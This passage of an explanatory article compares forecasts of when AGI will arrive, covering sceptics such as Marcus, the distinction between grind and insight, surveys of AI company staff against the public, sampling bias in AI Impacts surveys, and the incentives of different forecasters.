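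The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems that differ from their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. According to The Independent, he called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He was less successful at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in the field, and Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy". A defender of Marcus could answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check whether a proof is correct.

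Hassabis agrees with the sceptics about much of what is missing. In an April 2026 interview, he named continual learning, long-term memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, but he still expects AGI within three years. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long the solutions will take. Researchers often expect AGI soon and also think it needs a breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% believed both. Cybernews polled a small sample online, so the exact percentages mean little.

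One useful way to think about this disagreement is Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind", a large amount of work of a known kind, and "insight", an idea nobody has had yet. Project managers can estimate how long grind will take, at least on projects they aren't running. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because they know they can't schedule an insight. Extrapolation may give roughly the right date if continual learning only needs more engineering, but if it needs a new idea, past progress and the size of the budget are little help in predicting when someone will have it.

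### Who is answering

The people most confident of early dates tend to work for AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

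Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories, although nearly everyone agreed that AI might come to improve itself.

Company staff may know more, since they use better models than the public can. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. METR's findings inside Anthropic also surprised well-informed outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR estimated about 2 times.

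But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they work with colleagues who agree. They also have money at stake. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to a historic invention, and Infobae notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Hassabis has admitted that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments act.

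The AI Impacts surveys have the opposite problem. They probably under-represent researchers at the leading companies, because these companies publish fewer papers in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. In the newest round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. If researchers at the leading companies had answered in proportion to their numbers, the forecast date would probably have been earlier than 2042. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

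The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow down, which gives it a reason to publish alarming dates. But it announced later dates at the end of 2025, when its evidence supported them, and accepted the mocking headlines that followed. The sceptics also have interests. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of system he thinks will replace language models, and Marcus has criticised neural networks for decades.

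LEAP's superforecasters have less at stake than any of these groups, and they earned their reputation on questions with clear answers. Many of those questions concerned elections, wars and other events with historical precedents, where forecasters often do well by expecting little change. That approach worked badly for AI in 2025 and 2026. They have since adjusted, and by spring 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.
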